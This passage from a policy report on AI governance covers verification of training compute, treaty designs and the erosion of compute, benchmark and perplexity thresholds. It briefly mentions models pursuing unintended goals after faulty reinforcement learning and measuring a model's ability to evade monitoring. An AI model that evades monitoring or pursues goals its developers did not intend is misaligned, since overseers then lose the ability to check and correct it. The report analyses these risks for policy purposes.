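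**Limits on connections.** In training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters, while running a finished model takes much less communication. One proposal would limit data leaving an approved group of chips to less than one gigabyte per second. For a model with 10¹² parameters, at two bytes each, a full set of updates is 2 × 10¹² bytes. If a group had a single outside connection at the maximum speed, one exchange would take:

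2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

Ordinary training exchanges updates at every step, often several times a minute, so the limit would make a large run across many groups impractically slow. But newer methods exchange updates far less often. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are about a hundredth the size of the model in the example, but Al Ramiah and colleagues already doubt the long-term value of connection limits. Researchers have not published an analysis of which limit would stop frontier training without harming legitimate scientific computing.

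**Recomputed samples.** During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records which data it used between snapshots. Software sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of each snapshot, so the developer can't change it later without being detected. Inspectors then pick random stretches of the run, repeat the training from the snapshot at the start of each stretch, and check that they arrive at the snapshot at the end.

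They need to repeat only a small part of the run. If a fraction f of the stretches is false and inspectors check n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false stretch is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a run is divided into 100,000 equal stretches and 1% of them are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch. Those checks repeat only 0.3% of the work. The developer won't want to send its weights and data to a rival's computers, so the checks need a place that both sides trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

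Researchers have not yet proved these schemes secure or made them practical for frontier training. Even a perfect scheme would confirm only the work a developer declared. Inspectors would also need a meter to measure a chip's total operations. If the declared work accounted for only 60% of that total, they would know to ask about the rest.

**On-site inspection.** Inspectors can already check serial numbers and equipment, read electricity records and interview staff. Inspections need a lot of people, and a visit reveals little about what the chips did the week before. Operators could add power meters and connection monitors that detect tampering to existing data centres to cover the time between visits. These devices would show how hard the chips were working and how much they communicated, but not what they were computing.

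In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, partly from power use and network traffic. But the operators in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and Ansari found no systematic tests against operators who were.

An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on registers, meters and people. These could confirm that a data centre was switched off, but would have more trouble confirming that a running one was doing only permitted work. The draft treaty would require operators to switch off any chips whose use the technical body can't verify. That would make the ban much safer, but it could also idle many chips that were doing permitted work.

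Expert estimates of what it would take to build hardware that rival states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports. Ansari argues that the hardware needn't be impossible to break, as long as an attack leaves traces that inspectors can find, as a broken IAEA seal does. Even a powerful state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. It could do more damage by tampering with the chips' design or the factory, so the parties would have to inspect those too.

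### Sovereignty, secrecy and cheating

Both designs would create a hierarchy of states. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a few chip producers and an agency they would probably dominate would decide who else may have advanced AI. Belfield accepts that the Gulf states might resent this, as many countries resent the NPT for letting only some states have nuclear weapons. But the United States already decides who can buy advanced chips, and published standards would give buyers a clearer way to qualify than they have now.

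The draft treaty sets up a steeper hierarchy, in which a two-member Council could amend the treaty without any other country's consent. A country such as Britain or India would then have to accept the new obligations or go through the treaty's demanding exit process. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly, and they allow the Council to expand. Other governments would probably insist on votes before signing.

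Remote shutdown raises the most serious sovereignty problem. If chips stopped working without a regularly renewed digital licence, whoever issued the licences could disable the chips used by another country's hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories. Several governments could share this power so that none could use it alone. However, Ansari rates the technology for shared control of training runs as speculative, and nobody has designed an institution to manage it.

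Inspections could also expose trade secrets. Belfield says American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for fear of this. AI developers would have more to lose under the draft treaty, because the technical body must pass everything it receives to both the American and Chinese governments. A French developer seeking permission for a medium-sized model would have to accept that both governments would see what it submitted. The draft requires supervised access and bars inspectors from taking data away, but this wouldn't prevent them from remembering ideas they had seen.

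Military data centres are an even harder case. The draft would allow less physical access to sensitive sites and use more automated checks there. Neither power would be likely to sign without this exception, but a secret government project would be most likely at those sites.

The incentive to cheat depends on what a government expects to gain. Suppose a secret project is worth G if nobody discovers it and costs L if inspectors do, and the chance of discovery is p. Cheating pays if:

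(1 − p) × G > p × L

If a government expects to gain nine times as much from a secret project as it would lose by being caught, inspectors need a better than 90% chance of finding the project to deter it. Scher and colleagues would say there is no such gain, because a government that secretly built superintelligence would die along with everyone else. A government that agreed would need much less deterrence than one that expected lasting military superiority, and inspectors can't easily tell which view a government holds.

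Belfield's system gives states less temptation to cheat, because those that follow the rules can still train the largest models. It is also easier to check, since inspectors look for unsafe or undeclared training and don't have to prove that no large training is happening anywhere. But a properly declared and inspected training run could still produce something nobody can control, a risk that Scher and colleagues want to eliminate.

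Inspection cannot stop a state from breaking an agreement openly. The draft treaty lets most existing chips keep working, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start training at once. Destroying the chips would give other states much longer to respond, perhaps a decade or more, but would also end many useful services. Scher and colleagues mention an arrangement in which the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's clusters, but they leave it out of their draft.

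### Diplomacy in late 2026

No government has publicly proposed either design in full. OpenAI said in May 2026 that it supported an international body that included China, a broader membership than Belfield thought likely. A company's support helps, especially if it would have to open its data centres, but a company cannot make commitments for the US or Chinese government.

The two governments have started to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said afterwards that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said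 in its account that AI should always remain under human control.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Inspectors cannot check an unwritten promise, and even a written one about military decisions would be much harder to verify than a limit on training.

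On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and all the main chip-making countries except Taiwan, though the Netherlands is represented only through the European Union. Independent checks could be the start of an inspection system, but the list does not mention limits on training or control of chips.

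These efforts fit the early steps of a gradual path that Scher and colleagues propose alongside their treaty. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and research into verification. Secure communication channels follow, then yearly confidential reports on important AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel is part of this second stage. Advance notice would be a natural next request because it needs no new hardware and reveals little about how a model works.

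Chip policy is moving in the other direction. Belfield's system depends on exchanging access to chips for checks, but the 18-month ban on Blackwell sales proposed in the American defence bill would give China no way to earn access by accepting them. Congress could change this by letting the president lift the ban early in return for verified limits or inspections.

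## Keeping the rules current as AI changes

If the United States and China agreed to notify each other of large training runs, they would have to decide what counts as large. Most existing rules set a threshold in FLOP. But developers keep learning to train more capable models with the same computing power, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model one year may miss some a year or two later.

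### How a fixed threshold loses force

Suppose a capability, such as finding unknown software flaws, takes a training run of C FLOP today, and better methods halve that requirement every h months. After t months, a developer needs only C × 2^(−t/h). The requirement falls to a threshold T when:

t = h × log₂(C/T)

If a capability requires 10²⁷ FLOP and the threshold is 10²⁶, the compute required must halve about 3.3 times (log₂ 10) to fall to the threshold. If the halving time, h, is 8 months, this takes about 27 months. If h is 4 months, it takes about 13. After that, a developer can build a model with that capability without notifying anyone, although the law hasn't changed.

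Estimates of h vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from MIRI, cites studies in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which corresponds to a halving time of about 7.6 months to two months.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time (h) | From 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
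| 3 times (lowest estimate) | 7.6 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 8 times | 4 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 60 times (highest estimate) | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

The last column uses the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If the treaty's ban on research into better training methods failed and progress continued at the fastest rate, then after little more than a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be trained within that limit.

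The formula assumes that progress is steady and equally fast for every capability, which is unlikely. It is still useful for comparing how long a threshold lasts with how long it takes to change one.

### The American threshold in practice

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in both California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act. Outside estimates of the compute had been much higher. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026), some of the models trained below 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier.

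Anthropic remains a "frontier developer" under SB 53 if even one of its models is above the threshold. But according to the National Law Review, the law requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model, so on a literal reading many of the year's Claude models needed no report. A newer company that used equally efficient methods might not be covered by the law at all.

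The strongest Claude models may well have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure was consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods have since cut the requirement by about two thirds. If so, the next improvement would let a developer train a model as capable as Fable 5 without passing the American threshold. The US government thought Fable 5 dangerous enough to restrict in June.

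The European threshold of 10²⁵ has held up better, partly because the Commission did not follow expert advice to raise it. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶, with regular reviews. The higher threshold would have removed most of the 2026 Claude models from the category that the law presumes to be high-risk, though it seemed reasonable while frontier training compute was doubling every six months. The FRONTIER Act would write the same mistake into law by letting its regulator raise the threshold but not lower it.

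Ansari also points out that these rules rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Anthropic's disclosure surprised people who estimate training compute for a living, so a regulator would probably not have noticed an incorrect figure.

### What a training threshold leaves out

A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem. A model with 10¹² active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ to work through ten million. None of these operations count as training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that faster progress on most of its measures coincided with more inference compute and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The exception was a programming test that allowed only five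 attempts and no outside tools.

Barnett considers inference a smaller problem for inspections than for training thresholds. If dangerous performance requires a lot of inference compute, it may be possible only in large data centres, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

Distillation is harder to monitor. Suppose a small model has 10¹¹ active parameters and is trained on 10¹³ tokens of a stronger model's answers. Its training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. The stronger model, with 10¹² active parameters, uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to write those tokens, more than three times as much. A rule that counts only the small model's training run misses most of the computing used to produce the model.

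Developers can also spread training over several sites. MIRI's draft treaty leaves 16-chip clusters unmonitored. One such cluster would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but a hundred working together could reach it in about a week if communication between them caused no delay. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Lowering the permitted size would require more intrusive searches, and a competent adversary might disguise the transfers.

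AI that speeds up AI research makes h shrink. In the earlier example, a threshold lasted 27 months with an h of 8 months. If h falls to 4 months after the first year, the threshold lasts only about 19. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports fast progress in the relevant skills and increasing difficulty in measuring them. A regulator could therefore be using an out-of-date h when an accurate value matters most.

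### The acceleration of 2026

There is some direct evidence that progress has sped up. Before reinforcement learning, a model is pretrained to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own systems.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. These rates don't measure h directly, because a developer can reduce the loss with more compute as well as with better methods.

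A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. This fits the data well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz also reports that philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test data is limited.

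Two broader indexes of AI capability show no similar break. On 5 December, METR offered a hypothesis for the discrepancy, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The figures are too uncertain for a 2027 forecast, but even one period of rapid improvement in methods permanently weakens a fixed threshold.

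Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch estimated in October that the gap was six to seven months. If a closed model proves dangerous after its release, officials may have only that long to respond before the release of a similar open-weight model, which nobody could recall. Changing the EU's threshold would probably take longer. Officials would have more time if they knew about dangerous models before release.

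### Benchmarks and company size as triggers

When California reviews the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. These criteria are also useful for comparing the alternatives. Compute does well on the first two but is gradually becoming a worse guide to danger.

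Capability benchmarks still work when training gets cheaper, but their results come too late for a rule about training. Even if they are revised quarterly, as Hassabis proposes, they may not stay useful for the abilities that speed up AI research, which METR is finding harder to measure.

Company size is easy to check from audited accounts, and a company usually knows in advance whether it qualifies. Revenue tests like the one in SB 53 share out costs fairly, but they are a poor way to find dangerous models.

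The cost of training is a better indicator, but it loses force even faster than compute because chips get cheaper too. Assume that better methods halve the compute required every 8 months and that the price of computing halves every 24 months. The cost of a given capability then halves every six months:

1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6

As training gets cheaper, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would fall below a $100 million threshold in about 20 months. A test based on a company's total AI spending should last longer, because companies tend to spend their savings on bigger models.

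### OpenAI's case for perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is another way to express it:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the loss. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three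 years at the pace before 2026, but less than five months at the pace METR found afterwards.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Measuring the predictor should therefore track progress at its source. Pachocki wants developers to compare their measurements and use them in shared safety standards, and accepts that publishing OpenAI's measurements gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

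The main advantage of a limit on loss over a limit on compute is that developers can't evade it by making pretraining more efficient, since that also lowers the loss. Developers can also watch the loss fall during training and stop before they reach the limit, which they can't do with a test of the finished model. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for limits of this kind.

### Kaplan's reply

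Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes OpenAI's plan as a set of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan supports sharing the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

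Loss doesn't reflect the capabilities a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

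Developers could also make the figure look worse on purpose. According to the Chinese report 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan thinks changes to training could raise a model's loss without weakening it, at almost no cost. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but can be as capable as any other. An evaluator with access to the model might expose a simple trick by training it briefly on ordinary text and checking whether its loss drops suddenly. Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined developer.

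Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models pursuing unintended goals. The same Chinese report says Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds Anthropic's point that companies could use the extra time to find better ways to train models.

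Ivanov tried to measure how much a limit would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the open-weight frontier. The first rate is 52% of the second, so a perfect limit on perplexity might at most halve the speed of progress. The uncertainty range is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov says the result may not apply to closed models. Companies would also put more effort into methods the limit didn't cover, so the real slowdown could well be smaller.

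Another common objection is that models' scores are hard to compare because the models divide text into tokens differently and their developers test them on different data. This looks fixable, since Ivanov adjusted for the differences in tokens and used text from after the models' training data ended. A government testing office could collect new text and measure every model on it.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last of these is the measure most closely tied to the danger, but it requires records that only the company holds. Kaplan therefore wants independent auditors inside the companies to verify the figures.

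| Trigger | Known before training | Outside verification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Partly, from chip and power records | Better methods bring dangerous models below it |
| Capability benchmarks | No | Yes, with access to the model | Tests become too easy, and developers can aim to fail |
| Revenue or total AI spending | Usually | Yes, from audited accounts | Says little about a particular model |
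| Perplexity | Only as a forecast | Yes, with access to the model before reinforcement learning | Leaves out later training, and developers can inflate it |

Because these measures have different weaknesses, a law could use them to trigger different duties. A low compute threshold would suit early notice of training, because an unnecessary notice does little harm. Capability tests would suit decisions about release, when the model exists and a mistake would do more harm. Perplexity could serve during training as a warning that a model is turning out stronger than its compute suggests.

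### Which changes governments could not undo

Officials can correct a badly chosen threshold, but they may not be able to reverse what happens in the meantime. Barnett identifies 15 developments that would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to, grouped here by how hard they would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new training methods or greater use of inference; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of autonomous models |
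| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; distributed training; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways round chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The list assumes that governments would restrain AI as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes, by banning large training runs but allowing continued use of existing models.

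Barnett's argument depends on training being much easier to control than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. Once a government knows that a dangerous model exists, the model's owner can't easily prove that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones, so Barnett wants them to prevent such a model from being trained.

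The developments also reinforce one another. Better algorithms are a bigger problem if many chips are untracked, since a secret project can do more with them. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, which would make the ban harder to enforce. However, few researchers can advance the frontier, so a secret project that recruited them might attract attention.

The most doubtful assumption is that today's models are not "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett's definition of the term includes a model that could substantially help to develop a directly dangerous one, or that someone could modify to do so. Developers already use AI to speed up their research, and METR has found that the relevant abilities are improving quickly. On a strict reading of the definition, it may already be too late for governments to prevent such a model. On a looser reading, they still have time,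 but nobody knows how much. Given this uncertainty, Barnett concludes that governments should act before they are sure of the danger.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Barnett's list helps here because it separates mistakes that a later government could correct from those it probably couldn't. Chip registers and tracking are good candidates for early action, since they keep stricter measures possible and officials could abandon them if the danger proved smaller than expected. A ban on research would be much harder to justify on the same grounds, because its drawbacks would start at once.

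Much of the analysis doesn't apply to governments that want only a moderate reduction in risk. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may not matter for systems built on lawsuits or on companies' safety reports. Those systems would still suffer from outdated thresholds, but they could keep working after chips spread widely.

### Who revises the rules, and how quickly

California has considered two ways to keep its definitions current. *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, starting by 1 January 2027. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change. Early drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definitions, but legislators replaced this power with recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the Future of Privacy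 Forum's *California's SB 53*.

State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* shows that the department's first report is also due by 1 January 2027. SB 1047 would have given California a new binding definition by that date, but SB 53 will provide only advice. Legislators will still have to pass a bill, which would normally take effect in January 2028. On the estimates Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 3 to 60 over that year.

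Rulemaking by a regulator is faster, but it moves the debate into technical consultations that few people outside the industry can follow. The companies also have the best evidence of how quickly their methods are improving, and an incentive to understate the pace. Requiring approval from a separate board, as in SB 1047, or from elected politicians, as in the EU, provides some protection against industry influence. The FRONTIER Act's one-way threshold prevents a zealous regulator from extending the rules, but it would still let one influenced by the industry narrow them.

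A scheduled review forces officials to look at the question, but politicians can ignore its findings or act without waiting for them. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards on 18 November, six weeks before the department's report was due.

Expiry dates put more pressure on legislators, but they usually come too late to keep a compute threshold current. In the nine years before ARI's proposed law would expire, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost 20,000-fold even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, so ARI's plan depends on its separate power to adjust the threshold. Expiry also favours a law's opponents, because they need only block its renewal. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft Great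 American AI Act would have banned state laws about AI development for only three years. Expiry would then have favoured the states, because Congress would have had to renew the ban or let them regulate again.

Chip deliveries offer more frequent chances to revise the terms. A government that licenses each batch can require new reports or stronger location checks before approving the next one, without going through a legislature. But these negotiations are usually private, and negotiators have to weigh safety against investment and military help. The July rule for the UAE also removed most of these opportunities, leaving the renewal of G42's approval in April 2027 as the main one. Licensing deliveries also has little effect on developers in the United States, who don't need an export licence to buy chips at home.

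| Method | Rough time to change a threshold or condition | Where capture is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's rulemaking | Several months to a year | Technical consultations dominated by company experts |
| Scheduled review for legislators | A year or more | Lobbying after the report appears |
| Expiry date | Several years | Negotiations over renewal |
| New terms for each chip delivery | Weeks to months | Private talks that mix safety with trade and diplomacy |

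Legislators could also make a threshold fall automatically. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act allows updates but has no formula for them. If the law assumed a threefold improvement each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. With the highest estimate, it would fall to 1.7 × 10²⁴ in the first year. At the H100 speed and rental price used earlier, a run of that size costs about $2.3 million, so the law would soon cover many small firms whose models pose no unusual danger.

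The dispute would then shift to the rate in the formula. A cautious version could start with the slowest estimated rate and let the regulator pause the threshold's fall only if it published its reasons. Companies that wanted a looser rule would have to make their case in public, and the threshold would keep falling if the regulator did nothing.
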